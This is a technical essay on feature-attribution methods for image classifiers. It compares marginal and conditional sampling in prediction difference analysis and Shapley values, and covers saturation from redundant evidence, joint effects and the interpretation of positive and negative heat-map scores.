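The main theoretical argument for marginal sampling comes from Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2020). Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics (2023), in *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values*, explain it by distinguishing the real properties of a thing from the numbers that enter the model. The real properties can influence one another, but the numbers are only copies of them, and changing one copy does not affect the others.

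Photographs illustrate this well. Two neighbouring pixels have similar colours because they show the same piece of sky. But once the photograph is a file, someone can overwrite one pixel without affecting its neighbour. In the notation of causal inference, do(visible) means that an experimenter sets the visible pixels to their values, instead of merely observing that they have those values. Setting them gives no information about the hidden pixels, so

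p(hidden | do(visible)) = p(hidden)

The right-hand side is the marginal distribution. On this account, marginal sampling is the correct way to measure a pixel's effect on the network, and conditional sampling wrongly treats setting a pixel as if it were observing it.

Rozenfeld goes further and argues that nobody should use conditional averages for correlated features. The argument relies on causal Shapley values, which account for which features cause which. If x₁ caused x₂, the causal values in the example would be (1, 0), and if x₂ caused x₁, they would be (0, 1). The conditional Shapley values of (½, ½) are the average of the two. Rozenfeld concludes that conditional sampling assumes a causal link in both directions between every pair of correlated features, and so treats correlation as causation.

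The arithmetic is correct, but it does not quite support the conclusion. With two features, a Shapley value is the average over two orders, and each causal version keeps one of them, so the match follows from the definitions. A conditional average can also be read without any causal assumption, as the value to expect from the unit after seeing x₂ but not x₁. The mistake arises only if someone takes the ½ to mean that changing x₂ would change the output.

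Janzing and colleagues' causal argument is stronger, and it applies directly to prediction difference analysis. If a score is meant to measure the effect of overwriting a pixel, there is no reason to choose the new value based on the pixel's neighbours. But the averaging formula represents a prediction made without seeing the pixel, and someone making that prediction would use the neighbours to guess its value. The causal argument shows that marginal sampling measures a coherent quantity, but it does not show that this is the only quantity worth measuring.

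Other researchers have tried to improve Shapley values by adding knowledge of which features cause which. This seems unlikely to help with images, because neighbouring pixels are correlated through a common cause, the scene in front of the camera, and do not cause one another.

### What each choice costs

Kumar and colleagues argue that both kinds of sampling cause serious problems. Marginal sampling requires running the model on impossible inputs. In their example, a model has three features, and the third is always the product of the other two. When a sampler replaces the third feature without regard to the others, this relation fails, and the model receives a combination that was absent from its training data. Its output on that combination may be unrelated to what it learned, but still affects the attribution scores.

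The same happens with patches from other photographs. A network's accuracy on real photographs doesn't show how differently it may behave on such composites. Rozenfeld regards off-distribution inputs as a practical problem of sparse data or poor extrapolation, which users can often at least partly fix. This view is more plausible for a table with a few columns than for images, where almost every marginal sample produces a visible seam.

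Computing exact Shapley values for n features with conditional sampling requires 2ⁿ different distributions, one for every set of visible features. Kumar and colleagues point out that this means modelling many relationships in the data that the network may not have learned. Prediction difference analysis avoids most of this modelling because it needs only one conditional distribution per patch.

A less obvious problem is that conditional scores depend on how many copies of a feature the user counts. Suppose that a unit multiplies two independent features, A and B, which both average 0 over the data set and are both 1 in this case. Their Shapley values are ½ each. Now add a feature C that is always equal to B. According to Kumar and colleagues' formulas, A's conditional Shapley value rises to ⅔, while B and C get ⅙ each. B and C carry the same information, but together they get ⅓, down from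 the ½ that B had alone, although the unit's output has not changed.

Removing one feature at a time makes the effect even greater. Without C, B scores 1. With C visible, a conditional sampler can recover B exactly, so B's score drops to 0, while A still scores 1. Saving a photograph at a higher resolution, or cutting it into smaller superpixels, adds near-copies like C. The conditional score of a single pixel or superpixel then tends to shrink, even if the network relies on the same part of the scene. With marginal sampling, adding C does not change the scores if the unit does not use C.

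### Discarding the strangest samples

Blöbaum and Minorics, who had helped develop the causal argument, later worked with Taufiq to keep marginal sampling but avoid its unrealistic inputs. They proposed *manifold-restricted interventional values*. The user still draws hidden features from the marginal distribution, but averages the model's output only over samples that fall inside a chosen region of realistic inputs.

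In practice, the user trains a classifier to recognise realistic inputs. If g is its output, close to 1 for a realistic input and close to 0 for a strange one, the value function is

v(S) ≈ average of (f × g) / average of g

where both averages run over the marginal samples. A sample that the classifier rejects hardly counts. The size of the region controls the compromise. A region that contains every possible input gives ordinary marginal values. Shrinking it protects the scores from the model's behaviour on strange inputs, but makes them worse estimates of the effect of each feature.

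Taufiq and colleagues tested this on two features with a correlation of 0.85, using a model that returned the first feature and ignored the second. They computed Shapley values at 500 points and counted how often the ignored feature got the larger score. This never happened with marginal sampling, but did at 4 per cent of the points with the restricted version and at more than 30 per cent with conditional sampling. They then changed the model so that it also used the second feature, but only outside the region containing 99.9 per cent of the data. With marginal sampling, the second feature now got the larger score at more than half of the points, compared with about 10 per cent with the restricted version.

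The compromise works well in this test but fails when pixels determine each other completely. In the example of two identical pixels, suppose each can only be −1 or +1. If x₂ is +1 and the marginal sampler draws −1 for x₁, the classifier rejects the pair because the two pixels never differ in the data. Only draws of +1 are kept, so removing x₁ gives a score of 0, as it does with conditional sampling.

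Pixels in real photographs are less strictly linked, but a patch copied from another photograph rarely fits its new surroundings. A strict classifier would reject nearly all such patches, leaving few samples to average, while a lenient one would accept patches with visible seams. Taufiq and colleagues' main experiments used synthetic and tabular data, so they do not show whether any level of strictness works well for photographs.

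### Interactions between correlated pixels

Correlation also makes it harder to measure interactions. If a unit adds one function of x₁ to another function of x₂, the pixels do not interact within the unit, and a measure of interaction should be zero. For two pixels, the Shapley interaction index is

v(both) − v(x₁ only) − v(x₂ only) + v(none)

In the example of two identical pixels, the unit does not use x₂, so x₁ cannot interact with it. The index is correctly 1 − 1 − 0 + 0 = 0 with marginal sampling, but it is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1 with conditional sampling.

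Blücher and colleagues criticize marginal sampling but concede that Shapley interactions satisfy their no-interaction condition only with marginal distributions. Their own measure for prediction difference analysis draws the contents of the two patches separately and gives 0 in the example.

Enouen and Liu instead interpret the −1 as a correct sign that x₁ and x₂ have *redundancy*, meaning that they share the same information. They distinguish this from *synergy*, where features contribute more together than separately. They criticize the Shapley value for dividing every interaction equally among the features involved, which hides which kind it was. For example, the redundant pair gets (½, ½), but so do the two independent features that a unit multiplies, a case of pure synergy. Removing one feature at a time with conditional sampling distinguishes these examples, giving (0, 0) for the redundant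 pair and (1, 1) for the multiplied features.

Enouen and Liu propose checking whether Shapley values can be trusted on a data set by training an additive model, which sums separate contributions from the features and so cannot represent interactions between them. If the additive model is as accurate as the original network, interactions matter little. On photographs of birds from 200 species, a ResNet-50 was 65.0 per cent accurate. An additive version that used single patches was 33.2 per cent accurate, and one that used blocks of three by three patches was 46.8 per cent accurate. Enouen and Liu see this as significant evidence that Shapley values oversimplify image networks. They acknowledge that a better additive architecture might close some of the gap, so the difference in accuracy does not directly measure how much a map leaves out.

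### A test with fraud analysts

Most of this debate concerns definitions, but Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, tested how people respond to the different kinds of scores. They compared eight variants of the Shapley value on five data sets, covering maternal health, credit, income and card fraud. The 37 participants, five of them professional fraud analysts, completed 3,735 case reviews. For each case, they saw a model's risk score and, except in a control condition, a bar chart of the four features with the largest Shapley values. They did not know which variant they were seeing. They decided whether the case was risky, stated their confidence and rated the explanation as clear or confusing.

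The variant rated clearest draws every hidden feature independently from its own distribution. This ignores more correlations than ordinary marginal sampling does, which takes all the hidden values from the same row of data. The odds of a "clear" rating were 1.52 times the average for the independent variant, 1.23 times for conditional sampling and 1.18 times for ordinary marginal sampling. The last two did not differ reliably from the average.

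No variant reliably improved the participants' decisions, but conditional sampling made them more confident. Their odds of higher confidence were 1.58 times those without an explanation, compared with 1.11 times for ordinary marginal sampling. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues warn that people may come to trust a model more without judging its predictions any better. The three samplers also scored the same, 0.16, on a version of the deletion test.

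The comparison was somewhat unfair to conditional sampling. To produce scores quickly, Oliveira e Silva and colleagues trained neural networks to predict the Shapley values. The predicted top feature matched that of a slower reference calculation in 82 per cent of cases for the independent variant, but only 63 per cent for conditional sampling. Participants may therefore have often been judging inaccurate estimates of the conditional Shapley values.

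These results are also weak evidence about images, as Oliveira e Silva and colleagues acknowledge. Their tables had between 6 and 54 named features, such as "age", and a person can easily imagine a different age with everything else unchanged, but people don't look at images one pixel at a time. Drawing each missing pixel independently would also fill the gap with coloured static.

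## Why removing one patch can change nothing

A patch may score near zero because the network ignores it, but there are other possible causes. The sampler may have put the removed content back, as LaMa did with the rose hips. Or the rest of the image may contain enough evidence for the same output, as when a photograph shows two zebras and the removed patch covers the head of only one. This second cause is called *saturation*, and it produces a near-zero score whatever the sampler puts in the gap.

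### One OR one

*Contextual Prediction Difference Analysis for Explaining Individual Image Classifications* (Gu and Tresp, 2019) illustrates saturation with a classifier that has three features, each either 0 or 1. It gives a class the probability max(x₁, x₂, x₃), which is 1 for the input (1, 1, 0). Replacing any one feature leaves the maximum at 1, because at least one of x₁ and x₂ is still 1. All three features therefore score 0, with marginal or conditional sampling and with any number of samples.

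Here the classifier uses both features, and either one is enough. In the earlier example of duplicated pixels, by contrast, the unit used only one copy, and marginal sampling gave that copy full credit.

Štrumbelj and Kononenko had raised the same objection in 2010 against all methods that remove one feature at a time. Because "something OR 1" is always 1, each value in the expression "1 OR 1" looks irrelevant when the other is visible. The scores of zero are correct, since removing either value alone changes nothing, but they call it an error to conclude that both values are irrelevant.

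*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) uses "saturation" in another sense, to mean a flat stretch of a function, where the gradient is close to zero. In one example, the output rises by 0.993 as a feature goes from 0 to 1, but the slope at 1 is only 0.034. Removing the feature therefore reveals an effect that the gradient barely reflects. Both approaches can fail when evidence is redundant. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (2017) describes a small network with two inputs, both equal to 1, where setting either to 0 leaves the output unchanged and the gradient is also zero.

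### The zebra test

To show that saturation affects real networks, Gu and Tresp made three altered copies of a photograph of two zebras. One lacked a zebra's head, and the other two each lacked part of a body. They recorded the probability that each of five networks assigned to "zebra".

| Network | Intact | Head removed | Part of body removed | Another part removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
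| AlexNet | 0.9999 | 0.9999 | 0.9999 | 0.9999 |
| VGG16 | 0.9999 | 0.9995 | 0.9999 | 0.9997 |
| Inception V3 | 0.9999 | 0.9999 | 0.9999 | 0.9999 |
| ResNet | 0.9985 | 0.9987 | 0.9975 | 0.9987 |
| DenseNet | 0.9805 | 0.9711 | 0.9900 | 0.9873 |

Every probability changed by less than 0.01, and the largest change was an increase. Gu and Tresp reached the same conclusion when they filled the gaps with random noise.

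However, they scored the removals by probability difference, which can be small near 1 even when the odds change a lot. Removing the zebra's head raised VGG16's combined probability for all the other classes from 0.0001 to 0.0005. The weight of evidence for this change is about 2.3 bits, nearly as much as for a fall from 0.9 to 0.6, though the estimate is rough because the published figures are rounded. With the Laplace correction for ImageNet, it shrinks to 0.5 bits. So VGG16 probably responded to the missing head, and the softmax hid most of the response. For AlexNet and Inception V3, four decimal places are too few to show whether they responded.

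Gu and Tresp anticipated this objection and repeated the test with logits. They found that using logits does not always avoid saturation, and gave Inception V3 and ResNet as examples. This is better evidence of redundancy than the table, because logits have no upper limit that could cause the saturation.

They still prefer probabilities because their method is meant for classifiers whose logits may be inaccessible. But if the classifier reports enough decimals, a user can calculate the log odds from the probability alone, which undoes much of the softmax's flattening.

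### How often one region is enough

The zebra test uses one photograph, chosen to make the point. Shitole, Li and colleagues (2020), in *One Explanation is Not Enough*, studied redundancy more systematically, using VGG and the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet. They divided each image into a 7 by 7 grid of patches and looked for small sets of patches that kept at least 90 per cent of the original class probability with the rest of the image blurred or blacked out. Ten patches or fewer were enough for 80 per cent of the images.

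Many images had more than one such region. The most thorough search found at least two regions with no shared patches in about 18 per cent of images, and at least two sharing no more than one patch in about 31 per cent. Under the same one-patch limit, *From Heatmaps to Structural Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021) reports about 30 per cent for 5,000 images.

The 18 per cent matter most here because, if two sufficient regions share no patch, removing any one patch leaves at least one region whole. The class probability should then usually stay high, so every patch in the image can get a low score, as in the max example. Blurring probably inflates the 18 per cent figure somewhat, since it leaves some evidence visible, as it did in Agarwal and Nguyen's bird photographs. But even an image with only one sufficient region can have enough spare evidence to keep the class probability high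 when a 10 by 10 window is removed, since the window covers only about a tenth of one of these patches.

The same problem occurs with documents. *One Fact, Many Places* (2026) examines a procedure that masks each element of a page in turn and keeps a question for a benchmark if one element clearly supports the answer. The procedure kept 68 per cent of the questions whose supporting fact appeared once on the page, but only 37 per cent of those whose supporting fact was repeated elsewhere on the page. The second figure comes from 30 questions, although the gap appeared for every type of evidence.

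### Searching for a sufficient region

A search for the smallest region that preserves the output avoids giving every copy a score of zero, but it tends to pick one copy and neglect the others. Khakzar, Khorsandi and colleagues (2022), in *Do Explanations Explain?*, tested this by placing two patches on a background of random noise and adjusting the patches' pixels until the network gave the same output with either patch alone as with both. A fair method should then give both patches equal credit.

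Extremal perturbation, a method that searches for a small sufficient region, usually credited only one of the two patches. When one patch scored high, the other tended to score low (correlation −0.68). *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) describes the same behaviour in photographs with several objects of one class, where its method selects only a few of them.

FIDO's preservation objective should have this weakness too, because it also rewards the smallest sufficient region. Its deletion objective should do better with redundant evidence, since the search has to remove both zebras before the probability of "zebra" falls.

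### Keeping one patch and removing the rest

Gu and Tresp's remedy, *contextual prediction difference analysis*, reverses the procedure. It keeps one feature, replaces all the others and measures how much the output falls. It then divides that fall equally among the features it replaced. In symbols, for n features,

Rⱼ = f(all features) − f(feature j alone)

rᵢ = Σ Rⱼ / (n − 1)

Here f is the class probability, averaged over the replacements where features are missing, and the sum runs over every feature j except i. In the max example with the input (1, 1, 0), the calculation goes as follows:

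1. Keep x₁. The output is still 1, so R₁ = 0.
2. Keep x₂. The output is again 1, so R₂ = 0.
3. Keep x₃, which is 0. The output falls to 0, so R₃ = 1, and x₁ and x₂ get half of this each.

The scores are 0.5, 0.5 and 0, which identify the two features that support the class. But step 3 sets missing features to 0, whereas the formula averages over their possible values. If each feature is independently 0 or 1 with equal probability, keeping x₃ gives an average output of 0.75, so R₃ is 0.25 and the scores are 0.125, 0.125 and 0.

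The example also depends on x₃. With only x₁ and x₂, keeping x₂ and replacing the rest is the same as removing x₁, so the contextual method becomes ordinary prediction difference analysis and both scores are 0 again. If we add a fourth feature that the classifier ignores and set missing features to 0, the scores become ⅔, ⅔, ⅓ and ⅓, so even the ignored feature gets credit. This happens because rᵢ equals f(feature i alone) / (n − 1) plus a constant that is the same for every feature. The map therefore ranks patches by the classifier's output for each patch alone, and only this ranking is easy to interpret.

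Even the ranking can fail when features work together. Suppose the output is min(x₁, x₂), which is 1 only when both features are 1, and the classifier ignores x₃. On the input (1, 1, 0), with missing features again set to 0, keeping any single feature gives an output of 0. All three contextual scores are therefore 1, while removing one feature at a time correctly gives 1, 1 and 0. The contextual method works well where parts of an image can replace one another, as with two striped zebras, and badly where the network needs a combination of parts.

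Applying the formula literally to an image would mean keeping a patch of 20 by 20 pixels and sampling the other 99 per cent. Gu and Tresp avoid this by enlarging the patch to fill the input, 224 by 224 pixels, and running the network on it once. They take the patch from the original photograph, which often has a higher resolution, so that the enlarged version is less blurred.

This assumes that the classifier's output stays much the same when content moves or changes size. An ImageNet network may recognise zebra stripes at eleven times their usual width and height, but Gu and Tresp consider the method unsuitable for networks trained on objects in a fixed position, such as the digits of MNIST. An enlarged patch can also fall outside the training distribution, so a low score may mean only that the network doesn't recognise a close-up.

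With a patch every five pixels, the method runs the network 1,681 times per map. On a Tesla K80 graphics card, a map for VGG16 took 43 seconds, compared with 87 minutes for prediction difference analysis. In a photograph of a tiger, the original method marked the grass as evidence and the contextual method marked the tiger. Gu and Tresp attribute the difference to saturation, since removing part of the tiger hardly changed the output and the small effects of the grass stood out. They also report better results than the original method in a numerical test that included gradient methods.

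### What calibration can recover

Blücher and colleagues reply that temperature scaling can deal with saturation without any change to the original method.

Temperature scaling helps when the softmax has hidden a change in the logits. If we treat the VGG16 result as a choice between "zebra" and everything else, a temperature of 2 changes the probabilities from 0.9999 and 0.9995 to 0.990 and 0.978, so the difference between them grows from 0.0004 to 0.012. But scaling can't help if removing a patch leaves all the logits unchanged, because the scaled logits are then unchanged too. This happens in the max example, and in any network when the rest of the image contains enough evidence to keep the logits the same.

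### Joint effects

Blücher and colleagues' other proposal deals with redundancy directly. Besides removing two features separately, the user removes them together. The *joint effect* is whatever the two separate scores leave unexplained:

joint effect = effect of removing both − effect of removing x₁ − effect of removing x₂

In the "1 OR 1" example, each feature is equally likely to be 0 or 1, independently of the other. Removing either feature alone changes nothing, because the other is still 1. Removing both lowers the average output from 1 to ¾, because three of the four possible inputs contain a 1. The joint effect is this drop minus the two individual effects, or ¼ − 0 − 0 = ¼.

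This shows that the two features matter together, but doesn't yet assign credit to either. To do that, Blücher and colleagues define a *shielded main effect*, the effect of removing one feature when the other is already hidden. It equals the effect of removing both minus the effect of removing the other alone, or equivalently the feature's own effect plus the joint effect.

| Input (x₁, x₂) | Removing x₁ | Removing x₂ | Removing both | Joint effect | Shielded effect of x₁ | Shielded effect of x₂ |
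| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (1, 1) | 0 | 0 | ¼ | ¼ | ¼ | ¼ |
| (1, 0) | ½ | 0 | ¼ | −¼ | ¼ | −¼ |
| (0, 0) | −½ | −½ | −¾ | ¼ | −¼ | −¼ |

A feature's shielded effect is ¼ if its value is 1 and −¼ if its value is 0, whatever the other feature's value. At (1, 1), the two shielded effects add up to ½, twice the effect of removing both features, because each includes the evidence that the features share. Adding a *shielded joint effect* of −¼, which is the joint effect with its sign reversed, corrects this double counting. Štrumbelj and Kononenko's Shapley value for each feature is ⅛, the average of its ordinary effect, 0, and its shielded effect, ¼.

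Blücher and colleagues measured joint effects on MNIST digits, using a calibrated network that was 97.8 per cent accurate. For each digit, they paired the highest-scoring patch of 4 by 4 pixels with every other patch. Only a few patches interacted strongly with it. On a 5, for example, the upper-left corner interacted with the white space at the lower right. These patches were largely the same whether the replacements were copied from training digits or came from an autoencoder.

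They also tested five randomly chosen bird photographs, using VGG16 and superpixels. The highest-scoring superpixels had the largest joint effects, some with distant parts of the image, while randomly chosen superpixels had small ones. The maps show that interactions exist in photographs, but they barely test the remedy for saturation, because the predicted class probabilities ranged from 0.15 to 0.98, well below the 0.9999 in the zebra test.

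### The cost of removing pairs

Measuring the joint effect of two patches takes one more average, with both removed. For an image with 200 superpixels and ten samples per average, comparing one superpixel with all the others takes 1,990 runs of the network, in addition to the 2,000 for the single removals. Comparing all pairs takes 199,000. Computing an exact Shapley interaction would require repeating the comparison for every possible set of the other 198 superpixels, about 4 × 10⁵⁹ sets per pair.

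An approximate method would need far fewer runs. Blücher and colleagues estimate that the runs needed by a version of KernelSHAP for interactions would scale with the number of samples times the square of the number of features, and they call this infeasible even for MNIST. But with 200 superpixels and ten samples, that is roughly 400,000 runs, slightly fewer than the original sliding window needs. Much of the saving therefore comes from measuring only a few chosen pairs.

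Choosing those pairs is difficult when the network is saturated. Blücher and colleagues start from the patches with the highest individual scores, but in "1 OR 1" both features score 0 individually, so this rule gives no reason to examine either. The user would have to guess a pair from the photograph, such as the two zebras, or test every pair.

Removing pairs is also not enough if three pieces of evidence are each sufficient on their own. In a photograph of three zebras, removing any two can leave the output unchanged because the third is still there. Blücher and colleagues extend their definition to groups of any size, but with 200 superpixels there are 1,313,400 groups of three to test.

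## How to read positive and negative scores

A patch's score is positive if the unit's value falls on average when the sampler's contents replace the patch, and negative if the value rises. Zintgraf and colleagues colour positive scores red and call them evidence for the class, and colour negative scores blue and call them evidence against it. Both labels refer to a comparison between the patch's original contents and the sampler's replacements.

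### Compared with what

In the earlier example, conditional sampling fills the gap with a dog's face 70 per cent of the time and with a cushion otherwise, so the average probability of "pomeranian" is 0.69. If the photograph shows the face, the probability difference is 0.90 − 0.69 = +0.21. If it shows the cushion, the difference is 0.20 − 0.69 = −0.49. The cushion gets a strongly negative score because it is where the sampler usually draws a face. With marginal sampling, only one filling in a hundred is a face and the average is 0.207, so the same cushion scores −0.007.

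The two conditional scores cancel out when weighted by their probabilities: 0.7 × 0.21 − 0.3 × 0.49 = 0. This holds for any patch and any unit when the score is a plain difference and the sampler draws contents as often as they really occur. So if some contents of a patch score positive, others must score negative. A dog's ear can score negative for "dog" just because it is less dog-like than the ears the sampler usually draws.

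An empty region can also score positive or negative. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) trained networks to tell cats from dogs after stamping a translucent watermark on 80 per cent of the dog photographs and 20 per cent of the cat photographs. The networks relied on the watermark. Their area under the ROC curve, the chance of ranking a random dog above a random cat, fell from 0.92 to 0.79 on test photographs where the watermark was equally common in both classes. In prediction difference analysis of a dog photograph without a watermark, a marginal sampler would insert pieces of watermark into the empty area about half the time. This should raise the probability of "dog", so the area would score negative. A sampler that continued the plain background would score the area near zero, so only the marginal sampler's map would show that the network uses the watermark's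 absence.

### The class and its rivals

The sign of a score also depends on its unit. Suppose a network distinguishes two species of elephant and a third class, and their logits on a photograph are 5, 4 and 0. The softmax gives the first species a probability of 0.73. The table shows three patches, each with a single filling, so no averaging is needed.

| Effect of replacing the patch | New probability of the first species | Weight of evidence | Activation difference of the first logit |
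| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First logit falls by 1 | 0.50 | +1.44 bits | +1 |
| Both elephant logits fall by 1 | 0.72 | +0.04 bits | +1 |
| Second logit falls by 1 | 0.88 | −1.40 bits | 0 |

The top row could be an ear typical of the first elephant species, the middle row a trunk, and the bottom row a mark typical of the second species. The trunk scores as high as the ear in a map of the first logit but close to zero in a map of the probability, because replacing it lowers both species' logits equally and only the third class gains probability. Even if replacing the trunk lowered both elephant logits by 4, its score in the probability map would be less than 1 bit.

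The log odds of a class, measured in natural logarithms, are

log odds = own logit − ln Σ exp(other logits)

The weight of evidence therefore has two parts, one from the class's own logit and one from the logits of the other classes. For the three patches, the first part is +1.44, +1.44 and 0 bits, and the second is 0, −1.40 and −1.40 bits. With many fillings the split is only approximate, because the method averages the probabilities before taking logarithms.

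Zintgraf and colleagues found this pattern in AlexNet, using a photograph whose three highest-scoring classes were all kinds of elephant. The maps for the three logits looked similar, since the same features identify any elephant. The maps for the three probabilities differed, mainly at the ears, which the researchers call the crucial difference. They saw the same result with different dog breeds.

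A pixel can also get a positive score because it lowers the logit of a competing class. In a photograph of a balloon, the basket scored much higher than anything else in the VGG network's map, and the second most probable class was "parachute". Zintgraf and colleagues suggest that the network had learned to use a square basket to tell balloons from parachutes. If so, the basket may score high because it lowers the "parachute" logit, while barely changing the "balloon" logit. A map of the "balloon" logit would help to settle this.

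Logit maps can give a positive score to a patch that has no effect on the classification. Adding the same number to every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so a patch that raises every logit by 1 gets a positive score for every class without changing the classification. To see why the network chose one species over the other, a reader can score each patch by its effect on the difference between the two logits. The three patches in the table then score +1, 0 and −1, and any equal shift in both logits cancels.

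### Maps of hidden units

For a hidden unit, red marks regions whose actual content raises the unit's activation compared with the replacements. This alone is not evidence for any class, because the unit may raise some logits and lower others through the later layers.

A convolutional layer has thousands of units, and in the early and middle layers each one responds to only a small part of the image. Zintgraf and colleagues therefore made one map per feature map by averaging the activation differences of all the units in its grid. Because the score is a difference, the result is the same as a map made for the grid's average activation. This average is, up to a constant factor, the quantity that Zeiler and Fergus recorded with their grey square.

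In GoogLeNet, they found that the first layer responded to simple patterns such as edges, and a middle layer to parts such as a cat's facial features. Few feature maps in the last convolutional layer responded at all. To find out what a single feature map does, they compared its responses across several photographs. One in the middle layer responded mostly to animals' eyes, and another mostly to the background.

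That the feature map responds to eyes is a good hypothesis, but it is based on only a few pictures. A feature map that responds to any small dark disc would look the same on photographs of animals. Photographs of buttons or wheels would distinguish the two explanations. The Gaussian sampler may also exaggerate the effect, since it can rarely redraw an eye it has removed.

Averaging over the grid hides opposite effects. Suppose a feature map has 28 by 28 units, and replacing an eye lowers four of them by 10 and raises 40 others by 1. The changes cancel, so the eye scores 0. Averaging also favours weak, widespread effects over strong, local ones. If replacing an eye lowers a single unit by 10, the eye scores 10/784, or about 0.013. A patch whose replacement lowered every unit by 0.02 would score higher, at 0.02.

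Negative scores need particular care because many networks, including GoogLeNet, set negative activations to zero. If a unit is at zero on the original image, replacing a patch can only leave it there or raise it, so every patch scores zero or below. The blue parts of such a map may therefore show where the replacement pixels activated the unit, rather than where the original pixels suppressed it.

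### Published readings of negative regions

The best-known negative region covers parts of a cockatoo's body. GoogLeNet classified the photograph correctly, and the map is red on the bird's face and blue on those parts. Zintgraf and colleagues write that the blue parts are most likely evidence for "white wolf", the classifier's second-ranked class. This is plausible because white plumage can resemble white fur. But the paper does not show a map for "white wolf", so the explanation is a guess based on the ranking of the classes.

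Zintgraf and colleagues explain other blue regions in the same way. In the 2016 version, large parts of a tabby cat's face are blue for GoogLeNet while the ear is bright red, and they suggest that the face looks more like another class of cat. In the 2017 appendix, they explain the blue areas on a scuba diver by saying that the diver looks more like a teapot to the classifier. They don't report testing either explanation. The elephant maps come closest to a test because they include maps for the competing classes.

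Wei and colleagues interpret negative scores differently in an image of a macaw, which the network classified with 99.74 per cent confidence. The bird's long tail scored positive and its body negative, which they explain by saying that the body is less useful for telling macaws from other birds. That would explain a score near zero, like the trunk's +0.04 bits, but not a negative one. For the body to score −1 bit, for example, the network's confidence would have to rise to about 99.87 per cent without it.

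The filling might explain the macaw's negative score. Wei and colleagues drew the fill colours from the photograph, and some of them probably came from the macaw's own plumage. A patch of pure macaw blue or red could be stronger evidence for the class than the shaded feathers it replaced. The published map doesn't show whether this happened, but the altered images and the network's outputs for them would.

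Signed heat maps call for caution because it is easy to find an explanation for either colour. In a photograph of a penguin, VGG's map showed the head as evidence for the class, while AlexNet's showed it as evidence against. A reader who saw only one of the maps could have found a good reason for it. User studies give little reason to think that people notice wrong explanations. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) cites a growing number of studies in which showing people explanations did not improve their joint performance with the AI. In some of these studies, people's trust was also unrelated to how well the AI performed. The studies concern explanations in general, so they do not measure how well people interpret signed heat maps.

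### Checking the rival's logit

The guess about the white wolf is easy to test. Each run of the network computes the logits of all the classes, so a program that stores them can draw the map for any rival class without extra runs. If the cockatoo's body is evidence for "white wolf", it should be red in the map of the wolf's logit.

The test requires logits because, when two classes lead, the probability of one falls when the other rises, whatever the cause. In the elephant example, suppose that replacing a patch lowers the second species' logit by 1. The weight of evidence is then −1.40 bits for the first species and +1.44 bits for the second. If replacing the patch instead raises the first species' logit by 1, the scores are almost the same, at −1.44 and +1.44 bits. But the activation differences of the two logits are 0 and +1 in the first case, where the patch is evidence for the second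 species, and −1 and 0 in the second case, where it is not.

The rival class responsible for a negative score also may not be the runner-up. ImageNet has 999 other classes, and small changes in many of their probabilities can add up. A more thorough check is to list the classes whose probabilities fall most when the patch is replaced. If none stands out, the region probably shouldn't be described as "evidence for something else".

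### Fillings, noise and small windows

A negative score can also mean that the filling added evidence for the class. This may have happened with the macaw, and it happens when an inpainting model paints a second dog over a cushion. Looking at the individual fillings behind a strongly negative patch helps, because one of the ten may account for most of the rise.

Sampling noise affects signs more than it affects large scores. In the earlier two-pixel example, the typical error under conditional sampling was twice the true score of +0.05, so about three in ten estimates would have the wrong sign.

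For their brain scans, Zintgraf and colleagues hid every score smaller than 15 per cent of the largest one. This makes the map cleaner, but the threshold is not based on an estimate of the noise, so noise could pass it on a scan where every score is small. The bootstrap intervals of Blücher and colleagues are a better basis for hiding scores, because a program can leave a patch uncoloured whenever its interval includes zero.

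Zintgraf and colleagues could make little sense of the signs in maps with one-pixel windows, and the linear case suggests why. If a unit multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results, a pixel's score is

score = weight × (value − average replacement)

The weight may be positive for one pixel and negative for the next, as in a filter that detects edges. In fur or grass, the second factor also changes sign, because some pixels are lighter than expected from their neighbours and others are darker. The scores can then change sign from pixel to pixel even though the whole texture is clear evidence for one class.

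### Pixels that cancel noise

A network may also use a pixel that carries no information about the class on its own, because it helps remove noise from another pixel. Statisticians call such a feature a *suppressor variable*. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) gives an example with two measurement channels on the head. One records a brain signal mixed with the heartbeat, and the other records only the heartbeat. Subtracting the second from the first recovers the brain signal exactly, so the best classifier gives the two channels weights of equal size and opposite sign, although only one contains the brain signal.

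In a photograph, x₁ could be the brightness of an object and x₂ the brightness of the wall beside it. Both depend on the lamp, and the network subtracts one from the other to find how bright the object really is. In symbols,

x₁ = signal + noise, x₂ = noise, unit = x₁ − x₂ = signal

Suppose the signal and the noise are independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and variance 1. In one image the signal is 1 and the noise is 2, so x₁ is 3, x₂ is 2 and the unit's value is 1. Marginal sampling replaces x₂ with values that average 0, so the unit averages 3 and x₂ scores 1 − 3 = −2. Conditional sampling draws the replacements for x₂ given that x₁ is 3. Half the variance of x₁ comes from the noise, so the replacements average 1.5, the unit averages 1.5, and x₂ scores 1 − 1.5 = −0.5.

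| Noise | x₁ | x₂ | Unit | Score of x₂, marginal | Score of x₂, conditional |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | −2 | −0.5 |
| −2 | −1 | −2 | 1 | +2 | +1.5 |

The signal and the output are the same in both rows, but the sign of x₂'s score changes with the lighting. The brightness of the wall is independent of the signal, so the top row does not show that a bright wall is evidence against the class.

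The conditional score still has a sensible interpretation. Someone who saw only x₁ = 3 would estimate the signal at 1.5. Seeing x₂ as well shows that more of x₁ is noise than expected, which lowers the estimate to 1. Given the rest of the image, x₂ is evidence for a lower signal, and the score of −0.5 is the change in the estimate. The marginal score has no such interpretation because it compares the output with 3, which is not a reasonable estimate of the signal for anyone who has seen x₁. It does correctly measure how the unit's output changes when someone overwrites x₂.

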